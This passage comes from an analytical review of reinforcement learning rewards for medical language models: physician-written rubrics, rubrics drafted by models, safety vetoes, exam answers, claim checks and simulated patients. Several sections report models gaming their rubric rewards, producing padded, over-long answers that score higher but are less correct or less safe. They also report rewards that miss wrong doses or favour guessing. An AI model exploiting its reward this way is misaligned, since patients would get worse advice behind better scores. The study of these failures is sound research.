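Here w_i is the number of points for criterion i, and s_i is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator adds up only the positive points, so it is the highest total an answer can get. The clip turns any negative result into 0.

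Suppose a physician writes four criteria for the patient with the worsening asthma attack. The answer:

- sends him to the emergency department now (10 points)
- explains that his raised carbon dioxide is a sign of failing breathing (7 points)
- tells him how to use his inhaler on the way (5 points)
- suggests a sedative to calm him, which could weaken his breathing further (minus 8 points)

An answer that meets the first, third and last criteria earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 of 22 points, for a score of 0.32. The model writes three more answers to the same question, and GRPO turns the four scores into advantages by subtracting their mean (0.50) and dividing by their standard deviation (0.13).

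| Answer | What it does | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Emergency department, inhaler, sedative | 0.32 | −1.36 |
| B | Carbon dioxide, inhaler | 0.55 | +0.38 |
| C | Emergency department, inhaler | 0.68 | +1.36 |
| D | Emergency department only | 0.45 | −0.38 |

Training makes answer B more likely and answer D less likely, even though only D sends the patient to hospital. The carbon dioxide and inhaler criteria are worth 12 points together, so an answer can miss the most important criterion, worth 10, and still score higher. Raising that criterion to 13 points would put D ahead of B, but real rubrics often have ten or more criteria, so an answer can make up for a serious omission in many more ways.

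The clip would also give a score of 0 to an answer that only suggested the sedative. An answer that met no criteria would get the same score, so GRPO would not penalize the dangerous answer more than the empty one.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known collection of physician-written criteria. It contains 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a clinician, and 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 different criteria. The model under test writes the next reply in a conversation, and a judge model checks the reply against the criteria for that conversation. Writing criteria for 5,000 conversations at 17.7 minutes each would take 1,475 hours and cost about $147,500 at $100 an hour.

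Most of the criteria in HealthBench apply to a single conversation, but a smaller set covers common situations and consists of criteria that physicians agreed on. One of these checks whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly. According to an analysis by Mahmoud and colleagues, about three quarters of the points in HealthBench reward an answer for containing something, and less than a quarter depend on checking that a statement is true or that the answer avoids something.

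Meeting a long list of criteria can take more than doctors normally write. *ClinConsensus*, the Chinese test, has 30 equally weighted criteria per case. When physicians answered 285 of its cases, other physicians found that the answers met 34% of the criteria on average. The researchers had removed cases on which models did well, which may have lowered that figure. Even so, a model that learns to meet most of the criteria on such a list will write far more exhaustive answers than a doctor would, and it isn't obvious that patients would benefit.

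A developer who trained a model on HealthBench's criteria could no longer use the test to measure progress. Developers who want to use rubrics as a reward therefore need new ones for tens of thousands of questions, and they have mostly used language models to write them.

### Criteria drafted from a reference answer

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the criteria for each question from a reference answer. They told it to sort the criteria into essential (an answer that omits one is invalid), important, optional and "pitfall" (covering common mistakes). A judge model then graded the trained model's answers during GRPO.

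Gunjal and colleagues report that their best rubric version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than a model trained with a judge that gave each answer a single overall mark. These gains are relative, so a 31% improvement on a score of 0.30 would bring it to 0.39. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which gives a model trained on rubrics an advantage. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller, but harder to explain by practice with rubrics.

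Rubrics also helped smaller judge models match people's preferences, which makes sense because a judge given the relevant facts needs less medical knowledge of its own. According to *Rubrics as Rewards*, the method did at least as well as rewards based on expert-written reference answers. But the criteria can only be as good as the reference answer behind them. Lyu and colleagues point out that the medical questions in this project were mostly exam-style, which come with an answer, unlike a patient's message.

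### What physicians' revisions added in ClinAlign

ClinAlign provides the most direct evidence on whether physicians improve the criteria. In every run, Lyu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, with GRPO on the same 7,034 questions and used Qwen3-32B to grade the answers. They changed only the criteria. The first set was GPT-5.1's drafts, and the second was those drafts after physicians had revised them.

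GPT-5.1 generated the third set of criteria from 119 general principles. To derive these principles, Lyu and colleagues grouped the physician-revised criteria by the urgency of the case, how uncertain it was, whether the user was a professional and what the user wanted. They drew principles from the patterns that recurred within each group, then refined them with physicians until everyone agreed. Under one principle, an answer should state its limits, avoid a definite diagnosis and suggest a low-risk way to find out more when only an examination or a test can settle the matter. For a new question, GPT-5.1 classifies the situation, retrieves about 23 matching principles and turns them into 7 to 20 criteria.

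| Criteria used in training | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench | Safety and ethics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 | 39.2 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 | 46.1 |
| Generated from 119 principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 | 42.2 |
| Principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 | 44.7 |

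All scores are percentages. HealthBench-Hard contains HealthBench's most difficult conversations, and the last two columns come from another medical test, LLMEval-Med.

The unrevised draft criteria raised the HealthBench-Hard score by 16.0 points, and the revised criteria raised it by 17.7. Compared with the drafts, the revised criteria gave scores 4.1 points higher on the full HealthBench and 6.9 points higher on reasoning, but 3.6 points lower on safety and ethics. The lower safety score is hard to reconcile with Lyu and colleagues' claim that the physicians' work made safety-critical behaviour such as triage more consistent. They report one score for each version and no repeated runs, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

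The comparison also can't show what the model would have learned without clinicians. Even the drafts depended on 21,102 clinician labels, because GPT-5.1 based them on the physicians' choices. The two versions differ only in the revision. Testing the value of the labels would require a third set of drafts, written either without the labels or with the original users' choices instead.

Training may also have been too short to use most of the criteria the physicians revised. Lyu and colleagues stopped when scores levelled off, typically within 20 training steps. If their batch size of 64 refers to questions, 20 steps cover 1,280 of the 7,034 questions.

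The 119 principles seem to be a better use of physicians' time than revising criteria for one question at a time. They did about as well as the revised criteria on HealthBench, and Lyu and colleagues could apply them to 16,872 further questions without asking physicians to review each one. Training on more questions seems to help. In a separate experiment with a fixed amount of computing, using up to 20,000 different questions worked better than repeating a smaller number, with the largest gains between 1,000 and 5,000. The principles don't avoid ClinAlign's $15,000 cost, however, because they came from the criteria that the physicians had revised.

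### A veto for unsafe advice

In the asthma example, answer A lost 8 points for suggesting a sedative but still scored above zero. *ProMedical* describes a reward that rules this out. Gemini 3 Pro drafted the criteria for 50,000 preference examples. Medical professionals corrected batches of 500, and the developers added the corrected examples to Gemini's instructions for the next batch. Experts eventually accepted 96.4% of what it wrote.

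The criteria have three parts. S₁ is the share of points for clinical content, between 0 and 1. S₂ counts extras such as empathy, and S₃ counts safety violations. The reward is

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,\,1+\beta]}\big(S_1 + \alpha S_2\big) - \lambda S_3, \qquad \lambda \ge 1 + \beta$$

where α sets the value of each extra and β limits how much the extras can add. If β is 0.2 and λ is 1.2, a perfect answer with every extra scores 1.2. A single safety violation brings it down to 0, no better than a harmless answer with nothing useful in it.

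The veto works only if the grader detects the violation. GPT-4.1 graded the answers against the criteria, matching experts 93.2% of the time, and the developers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on those grades. On a test labelled by physicians, this reward model detected 86.8% of safety violations, so about 13% would go unpenalized in training.

According to *ProMedical*'s abstract, GRPO improved Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy by 22.3% and its safety by 21.7%. These gains seem to describe better grading rather than better answers, because almost the same gaps appear in the paper's comparison of graders. The trained reward model ordered 86.6% of answer pairs correctly, compared with 64.3% for the untrained Qwen3-8B. On safety criteria, the figures were 87.4% and 65.6%. The evidence on answers is a chart in which the GRPO-trained model scores higher than models trained with two other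 kinds of reward, on both HealthBench and *ProMedical*'s own test.

### Criteria based on what happened to the patient

Nagar and colleagues trained CLR-voyance using hospital records, which show what the doctors did next. They took hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patient records, and cut each one at a random point. The model in training was given only the part before the cut. Another language model was given the whole stay and wrote a question about the next decision, a reference answer and a set of criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. A judge model then graded the answers from the model in training.

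Nagar and colleagues excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, to make it likely that the later care in the record had worked. This makes the record a better guide, but patients can recover despite a poor decision, and a model may lose points for proposing a different but equally good treatment. The rule also excludes many of the sickest patients, for whom doctors might most want a second opinion.

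GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on this test from 75.3% to 78.0%, about level with GPT-5 (77.8%). Nagar and colleagues then merged the trained model's parameters with those of the original model, which raised the score to 84.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from merging, which was possible only because reinforcement learning had changed the parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers lowered the score to 52.4%, apparently because the model learned to give one short answer. On HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, the merged model scored 0.415 and the original scored 0.364.

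The four physicians in the project reviewed the criteria for 230 cases and judged 89% of them relevant. The two orthopaedic surgeons judged 83% relevant, compared with 94% for the two family doctors. All four rarely added criteria. As in ClinAlign, this could mean that the drafts were good or that the reviewers were lenient.

The physicians' written comments on the model's answers were probably more valuable than their approval of the criteria. They noticed that the model gave too little weight to a patient's advanced age and sometimes proposed a new drug without mentioning those already prescribed, which is dangerous with opioids. Nagar and colleagues suggest adding criteria for both. A few hours of reading a trained model's answers can thus produce criteria that apply to every later case.

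| Project | Who wrote the criteria | What clinicians did to them | Who graded in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | A language model, from a reference answer | Did not write them | A language model |
| Lyu and colleagues | GPT-5.1, from physicians' choices | Revised every set | Qwen3-32B |
| *ProMedical* | Gemini 3 Pro | Corrected batches of 500 | A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels |
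| Nagar and colleagues | A language model that saw the whole hospital stay | Reviewed 230 cases | A language model |

None of these projects trained a model on criteria that physicians had written from scratch. Their results support using rubrics as a reward, but only ClinAlign tests what physicians add to the rubrics.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Training a model against a rubric can make its answers worse even when the judge applies the rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues examined this with the better of their two judges, GPT-OSS-120B. They had three leading models compare the trained model's medical answers with those it gave before training. The three preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they were shown the criteria, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% when they were not.

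On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Much of this is due to the criteria, because 90.2% of their points rewarded an answer for containing something. Training raised the share of those criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met among criteria about accuracy or avoiding something fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

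Longer answers also give a model more opportunities to be wrong. If each statement has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with 10 statements has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 40 statements has a 55% chance. Mahmoud and colleagues found more incorrect claims as the answers grew, but they describe this only as a correlation. They trained each version only once. Language models made all the comparisons, and clinicians might have judged the losses differently.

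*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar decline and attributes it to the way the points are added up. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from RubricHub, the collection of machine-written criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues also used. The model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria for each conversation but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the physicians' consensus criteria. When the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which required the answer not to bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

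The researchers could see the problem before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward. Training on this reward would therefore strongly encourage a model to name more items and do little to make it keep the most important advice.

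Their remedy is to put related criteria into groups and give credit for a group only if the answer satisfies all of it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

I_k is the set of criteria in group k, and W_k is the sum of the absolute values of their points. For each criterion i, q_i is 1 if the answer includes or avoids what the criterion says it should, and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only if the answer meets every criterion in the group.

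In the asthma example, a physician might group the emergency department with avoiding the sedative (18 points) and the carbon dioxide explanation with the inhaler (12 points). Answer A then scores 0, B scores 12/30, or 0.40, and C and D both score 18/30, or 0.60. The advantages become −1.63 for A, 0 for B and +0.82 for C and D, so training now favours the two answers that send the patient to hospital safely. But the groups can't be too large. If all four criteria formed one group, every answer would score 0 and GRPO would have no differences in reward to train on. With only one group, about two thirds of the sets of answers in the study received identical rewards.

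Grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised the score on the consensus criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. The full method, ProRubric, scored 36.8. It also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. Shortening the answers by 42% had little effect (27.1), as did changing the weights (25.3).

All of these scores are still far below the untrained model's 54.1, and grouping reverses only about a third of the drop. Points still add up across groups, so a model can still earn more by writing more. Some of the remaining drop probably comes from the problem Mahmoud and colleagues describe, that the criteria leave out most of the ways an answer can go wrong. The two explanations are compatible, and a developer would have to address both problems.

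The best result in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came from a much simpler method, supervised fine-tuning on the example answers that come with RubricHub. The fine-tuned model scored 66.3 on the consensus criteria and about 35 on the conversations' own criteria, where ProRubric also scored about 35. But fine-tuning lowered the model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points. ClinAlign's test of fine-tuning found no lasting gain on new questions, so the quality of the example answers may matter a great deal. A developer who has good example answers should try fine-tuning on them before paying for reinforcement learning.

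These findings cast some doubt on the HealthBench gains in the earlier projects. Gunjal, Lyu and Nagar and their colleagues report overall HealthBench scores but no separate scores for the consensus criteria, so a similar decline could have gone unnoticed. ClinAlign's higher safety and ethics score on a different test is some evidence against such a decline.

Developers can guard against the problem by having physicians write some criteria that are never used in training. A set of 300, at 17.7 minutes each and $100 an hour, would cost about $8,850. Developers who run these checks during training could stop the damage much earlier than those who test only the finished model. When the researchers repeated the ordinary rubric training and tested the model along the way, its consensus score had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 of the 300 steps.

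### Errors that leave the score unchanged

The main objection to rubrics is that they can't penalise a mistake nobody anticipated. A physician who writes criteria for a question about headaches may require the answer to recommend paracetamol and list the warning signs of a more serious condition. An answer that does both will receive full marks even if it gives a hundred times the safe dose.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how often this happens. They collected answers from OpenAI's o3 to questions from three medical tests that use rubrics. They defined 13 types of error with advice from clinicians. These included wrong doses, missed contraindications, invented evidence and advice to wait when a patient needs care. A language model then rewrote each answer to contain one error of a suitable type and left the rest unchanged. Software checked the edits, and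 another model checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment. Each test's usual judge scored the original and the altered answer separately against the test's criteria.

On all three tests, the most common result was a tie. Farrow and colleagues summarise the results with

$$A = W + \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

where W is the share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher and T is the share of ties. A perfect rubric scores 1, and one that can't tell the answers apart scores 0.5. If L is the share of pairs in which the altered answer scored higher, then A = ½ + ½(W − L).

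HealthBench scored highest, at 0.599, which means its criteria favoured the original answer only about 20 percentage points more often than the one with the planted error. LiveMedBench scored lower, and HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI test based on clinicians' conversations, was close to chance. HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench, so its criteria are less likely to cover a given error.

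Farrow and colleagues asked 12 reviewers, five of them doctors and the others medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist, whether the errors mattered. Two reviewers judged each of 117 pairs from HealthBench. In 80.3% of the reviews, they said the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. In the rest they said it would not, so some ties were reasonable. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs, and most of their disagreements concerned invented evidence, overconfidence, unnecessary urgency and additional diagnoses. But the reviewers agreed strongly that wrong doses and wrong thresholds, such as a mistaken blood pressure target, could change a patient's care, and these were among the errors that the rubrics were worst at detecting.

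On HealthBench, the original answer won most of the comparisons for only three of the 13 error types. For six types, the results were no different from chance. The criteria often covered advice to wait and wrong treatments, because a physician can anticipate them. Changing the judge didn't solve the problem, as ties were still the most common result when two other models graded a set of HealthBench answers.

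Nobody checked whether the original o3 answers contained errors, and the planted errors may differ from those that models make on their own. These limitations do little to explain why a dangerous dose leaves a score unchanged.

When an answer with the wrong dose scores the same as one with the right dose, GRPO reinforces both equally. This wouldn't by itself make wrong doses more common. Combined with a reward for adding content, however, it encourages the model to mention more drugs without encouraging it to get the doses right.

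Physicians can prevent some of this by including specific facts in the criteria. A criterion that limits an adult to 4 grams of paracetamol a day catches every overdose, so the physician has to anticipate that an answer will mention the drug, but not which wrong dose it will give. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues found that criteria about specific facts were twice as likely as others to distinguish the correct answer from the false one. Removing those criteria lowered the score on the hardest pairs from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%. But no physician can list the facts about every drug a model might mention.

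Farrow and colleagues also tried adding a criterion for each of their 13 error types. On a sample from HealthBench, the added criteria caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 86.4% of unnecessary urgency, but only 61.8% of wrong treatments. Because the criteria listed the kinds of error to look for, the judge's task was easier than it would be in practice. The judge also often marked real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. A model trained with that penalty would learn to avoid citing recent research.

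In the other remedy they tested, a language model split each answer into separate claims, searched for evidence on each and flagged the claims it couldn't support. On 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, this caught about 78% of the planted errors, including many wrong doses. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been false, but until clinicians check a sample of them, a developer who penalized flagged answers could be penalizing many sound ones.

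## Rewards from exam answers, fact checks and simulated patients

A rubric can miss a wrong dose if no physician thought to list it. Some training tasks have a more definite reference to check answers against. An exam question has an official answer, a clinic note has the conversation it summarises, and a simulated patient has a disease that the developer chose. A program can then compute the reward without anyone judging which of two answers is better. In mathematics, the program may only have to compare two numbers, but in medicine it usually needs a language model to make the comparison, which brings back some of the weaknesses of judge models.

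### Exam questions with known answers

HuatuoGPT-o1 was an early medical model trained this way. In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) started with 192,000 multiple-choice exam questions. They dropped questions that three small models all answered correctly and questions that might have more than one right answer, which left 40,000. GPT-4o rewrote these without the options so that HuatuoGPT-o1 couldn't pick from a list.

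The researchers used half of the questions for SFT on reasoning that had reached the right answer, and the other half for reinforcement learning with PPO. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 if the model skipped the reasoning. GPT-4o graded the answers, because a disease can have several names. The researchers checked 200 of its grades by hand and found that GPT-4o was right 94.5% of the time during reinforcement learning, compared with 74.5% for a program that matched exact words.

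Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on medical tests from 59.8 to 63.9, and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 71.0 to 73.4. In a comparison on the smaller model with the same reward, PPO added 3.6 points and DPO added 1.2. Chen and colleagues suggest DPO did worse because it was off-policy. The tests were mostly exam questions like those used in training, and current models already do well on such questions.

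The reward also encourages guessing. An answer of "I don't know" gets 0.1, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with a 20% chance of being right gets 0.28 on average. Guessing does no harm in an exam, but a patient may act on the guess.

### An agent that orders tests before naming a disease

Exam questions supply all the facts, so training on them can't teach a model to look for facts. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to gather them by ordering tests. The model reads the history of a patient with abdominal symptoms, then orders tests one at a time until it names one of four diseases: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis or pancreatitis. The cases are the records of 2,400 real hospital patients, so the training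 program has each diagnosis and can return the result of any test the patient had.

The reward for a sequence of tests T is

$$R = R_{\text{diag}} - \sum_{t \in T} c(t)$$

where R_diag is a fixed positive number for a correct diagnosis and a fixed negative number for a wrong one, and c(t) is the cost of test t. GRPO then reinforces the sequences that reach the right diagnosis cheaply.

After each result, the model also states its best guess and its confidence c, between 0 and 1. A separate reward trains the confidence. Before rescaling, it is log c if the guess is right and log(1 − c) if it is wrong. The average reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. For example, if its guesses are right 60% of the time, the reward averages −0.67 for a stated confidence of 0.6 and −0.98 for 0.9. Training roughly halved the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy,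 from 0.069 to 0.037. This method could help correct the overconfidence that Weilnhammer and colleagues found in chatbots.

| Model | Mean accuracy | Test cost per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent before training | 64.5% | $1,522 |
| Trained, without the cost penalty | 82.3% | $1,428 |
| Trained, with the cost penalty | 81.3% | $1,296 |
| Model given every available result | 92.8% | $3,793 |

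The cost penalty saved $132 per patient and lowered mean accuracy by only one point, but accuracy on diverticulitis fell from 82.1% to 75.0%. That drop may involve only a few patients. Developers who use such a penalty should still check accuracy for each disease, because the averages can hide a group of patients who needed the scan.

If the model orders a test that the patient never had, the program prompts it to choose something else. As Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge, the model can therefore learn to skip tests that doctors ordered unnecessarily, but not to order tests that doctors should have ordered and didn't. Every patient has one of the four diseases, so the model never has to recognise any other condition, such as an ectopic pregnancy.

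A second diagnostic agent, DxDirector-7B, was trained to save doctors' time. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship*, rewarded correct answers first, then preferred the line of questioning that asked physicians for the least help. Specialists reviewed its work on 160 real hospital cases and judged that it could replace a specialist's diagnosis in 60% to 75% of cases in many departments. The cases were spread over nine departments, so there were only about 18 in each. Penalising requests for help also gives physicians fewer chances to notice the agent's mistakes.

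For both agents, a correct diagnosis is weak evidence that the rest of the answer is good. A model that correctly diagnoses appendicitis gets the same reward whether it sends the patient to surgery today or suggests an appointment next week. It also gets that reward if it frightens the patient or doesn't tell her which symptoms mean she should come back sooner.

A developer could add the right level of urgency to the answer key. But urgency levels are clinicians' opinions, so someone would have to collect them.

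### Checking a clinic note claim by claim

For a clinic note, the reference is the conversation between doctor and patient. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, describe a method from Oracle Health, which sells software to hospitals. GPT-4o first splits each conversation into short factual claims, such as "the patient has had a cough for two weeks". The model in training writes three notes, and GPT-4o splits each of those into claims too. The reward combines two shares:

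$$R = 10 \cdot \frac{2PQ}{P + Q}$$

P is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports, so it falls when the model invents something. Q is the share of the conversation's claims that appear in the note, so it falls when the model leaves something out.

Suppose a conversation contains 20 claims and a note makes 15. The conversation supports 12 of the note's claims, so P is 0.80, and the note covers 13 of the conversation's claims, so Q is 0.65. The reward is 7.2. If the model changes "not allergic to penicillin" to "allergic to penicillin", P falls to 11/15, Q falls to 12/20 and the reward drops to 6.6. The reward is clearly better than ROUGE-L at registering this error, but getting the patient's job wrong would lower it by the same amount, because every claim counts equally.

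The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on about 800 conversations, then tested it on conversations from the same collection and on ACI-Bench, a dataset they had not used for training.

| | Supported claims (P) | Covered claims (Q) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 0.844 → 0.899 | 0.646 → 0.692 | 0.732 → 0.782 |
| ACI-Bench | 0.886 → 0.908 | 0.652 → 0.697 | 0.753 → 0.788 |

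The gains are modest, and the trained model still left out about 30% of the claims. Some of these omissions may be right, since a good note doesn't repeat everything a patient says. Setting the reward to zero for notes with a combined score below 0.6 gave almost the same result after two passes through the data instead of three.

No clinician judged the notes. GPT-5 compared the two models' notes on ACI-Bench. It preferred the trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity, and counted fewer omissions and invented statements in them. The paper's abstract also lists factuality among the gains, but the detailed results show that GPT-5 preferred each model's notes almost equally often for factuality. GPT-4o supplied both the reward and the main test scores, so any mistake it makes consistently would appear as progress in both.

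Even a perfect claim check would miss some faults, such as a note that contains every relevant fact but mentions the chest pain only after a paragraph about sleep. Clinicians would notice this quickly. If four physicians each compared the old and new notes for 40 conversations, spending ten minutes on each conversation, the test would take about 27 hours of physician time and cost about $2,700 at $100 an hour.

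### Baichuan-M2's simulated patients

A simulated patient lets a model practise asking questions. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Baichuan that was trained partly this way. A language model plays the patient from a script that combines real, de-identified medical records with a personality and a social background. For example, a patient short of money may resist an expensive treatment. A separate component checks each of the patient's replies against the script, because smaller models tended to contradict it or volunteer facts that the doctor should have to ask for.

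Another model, the rubric generator, writes criteria suited to the current point in the conversation. To train it, medical experts chose the qualities to assess, selected suitable criteria from a language model's drafts and gave each a weight from −10 to 10. Language models then expanded this set. On 100 cases, the generator's criteria matched the experts' selections 92.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 judged the matches, counting two criteria as the same if they assessed the same quality. The match rate therefore shows that the generator covers the right topics, but not that its criteria require the right treatment.

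The developers trained the model with reinforcement learning in three stages, first on questions with known answers, then on single medical questions scored with generated rubrics, and finally in conversations with the simulated patient. Answers grew long in the rubric stage, so the developers added a bonus of 4/√n for an answer of length n. The bonus is 0.2 at length 400 and 0.1 at length 1,600. It applies only when most answers to a question already score well, and the worst answers don't receive it. Answers became shorter while the HealthBench score kept rising.

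Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7 on HealthBench-Hard, ahead of every other open model at the time but behind GPT-5 (46.2). It also led the open models on the physicians' consensus criteria, on which rubric training had made the model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* much worse. The length bonus may have helped, though the developers didn't test its effect on those criteria.

Medical experts also compared Baichuan-M2's answers with those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on 57 difficult cases from Chinese hospitals. They preferred Baichuan-M2 in 67% of evaluations for communication, 43% for diagnosis and 34% for safety; the rest were ties or losses. The cases were written summaries of about 3,000 characters, so the experts didn't see the model question a patient. Neither this test nor HealthBench shows how training with the simulated patient affected the model's performance.

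*Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports that the patient simulator became unstable when it played patients who ask their own questions. The newer version plays a passive patient in 75% of conversations. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes Baichuan's later M4 as an agent system that keeps a memory of patients between consultations.

### Training on whole psychiatric interviews

Baichuan-M2 received its reward for one reply at a time, so a good question earned credit only if the criteria for that reply included it. *ResidencyRL* scores the whole consultation, which can run to 60 messages. In one of its cases, a woman with swollen lips says that she takes "a blood pressure pill" and names it only if the model asks which one. The drug is lisinopril, which caused the swelling. A model that doesn't ask will probably miss the diagnosis and lose reward at the end, so GRPO can reinforce the question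 even though its benefit comes many turns later.

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, used this method for a first psychiatric interview. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 48,243 psychiatric cases for training. The simulated patient has a changing mood and may withhold, play down or exaggerate symptoms. A blunt question about suicide early on may produce a denial, while the same question after some rapport may get a true answer. At the end, the model in training, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, submits its possible diagnoses and a plan, and Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the interview:

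$$R = \text{clip}_{[-6,\,3]}\big(3S - \max_i F_i - \max_j G_j - E\big)$$

S is the rubric score, from 0 to 1. The F terms are general safety penalties, such as 3 points for a treatment unsafe for the patient and 2 for invented facts. The G terms cover adversarial cases, in which the patient hides a crisis or demands something unsafe. They include 2 points for a missed warning sign and 1.5 for advice that isn't urgent enough. E covers technical errors and interviews of 30 turns or more.

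Recommending an unsafe treatment therefore reduces a perfect score to zero, while advising too little urgency halves it. Only the largest penalty in each group counts, so a model that has already recommended an unsafe drug receives no further penalty for inventing a fact. Adversarial cases made up 2% of the training mixture.

The study has the strongest human test of any project in this section. Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients in 60 cases, with each case played once with the trained model and once with the original. They didn't know which model was which. Another 15 psychiatrists graded the transcripts, with one grader per transcript.

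| Psychiatrists' assessment | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills (1 to 5) | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Good communication practices followed | 65.2% | 82.0% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment | 26.7% | 46.7% |

The trained model scored higher in 46 of the 60 pairs. Its average score on the clinical skills scale only just reached 3, which means "satisfactory", and more than half of its treatment plans were still inadequate. The study did not compare the model with human clinicians conducting interviews.

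The trained model also took a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the original. An interview that long would probably collect more of the history whichever model conducted it, and the psychiatrists playing patients could have guessed from the length which model they were talking to. The gain in score was not significantly correlated with the extra turns (0.18), but 60 cases are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Real patients may also give up before the end.

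With simulated patients, the same model needed only 16 turns and scored higher. Schmidgall and colleagues could not separate the effect of the patient from the effect of a different chat interface, but the simulator may reveal information too easily.

The automatic grader was unreliable on individual cases. It rated the trained model higher in all 14 pairs in which the psychiatrists did not. When the researchers used both simulated patients and the automatic grader, the gain they measured in each case had a correlation of only 0.09 with the gain the psychiatrists found. The simulation was therefore good enough to improve the model, but not to show how much it had improved or for which patients.

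This matters for the safety results, which come entirely from simulated patients and automatic grading. In 256 adversarial cases, training cut the rate of insufficient urgency from 30.5% to 12.9%, of missed warning signs from 10.9% to 6.2%, and of unsafe treatments from 6.2% to 0.8%. In 127 ordinary cases, the trained model still left out at least one critical question 60.6% of the time, down from 96.9% before training. A filter that blocks dangerous prescriptions in the model's output can't detect these missing questions.

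### The clinician work that remains

| Project | Building the training data | Checking the reward or the cases | Testing the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Reused exam questions | Researchers checked 200 decisions | Exam questions, no clinicians |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Reused hospital records | No clinician check reported | Hospital records, no clinicians |
| Jhaveri and colleagues | Reused conversations | No clinician check reported | GPT-5, no clinicians |
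| *Baichuan-M2* | Experts selected and weighted criteria | Experts selected criteria for 100 cases | Experts compared answers to 57 cases |
| Schmidgall and colleagues | Clinicians helped design the cases but did not review each one | 54 psychiatrists reviewed the test cases | 32 psychiatrists played patients and 15 graded |

The psychiatric study needed no preference labels, but 86 psychiatrists took part in checking and testing, including 54 reviewers, 15 of whom were also graders. Three psychiatrists reviewed each of the 128 proposed test cases, and 127 cases passed after revisions. Two further panels of clinicians and mental health experts listed the risks on which the adversarial cases were based.

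If a case review took 20 minutes, an interview 45 minutes and grading a transcript 30 minutes, the first round of reviews, the 120 interviews and the grading would have taken 278 hours. At $200 an hour, that would cost about $56,000, several times what ClinAlign paid its physicians, although ClinAlign's hourly rate was much lower.

The psychiatrists reviewed only the test cases. Language models wrote the diagnoses and recommended treatments in the 48,243 training cases, and when a recommended treatment is wrong, the model learns to give it as the correct answer. Reviewing every training case for 20 minutes would take about 16,000 hours and cost $3.2 million. Reviewing a random sample of 246 would take 82 hours, cost about $16,400, and give a reasonable estimate of how many training cases contain errors.

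## Grading models that outperform the clinicians who grade them

A psychiatrist's review of a training case helps only if she can tell when the recommended treatment is wrong. Every label, edit and criterion that clinicians supply depends on the same ability, which becomes less certain as models improve. On some tests, models already do better than the doctors who would grade them.

### Two tests in which models beat physicians

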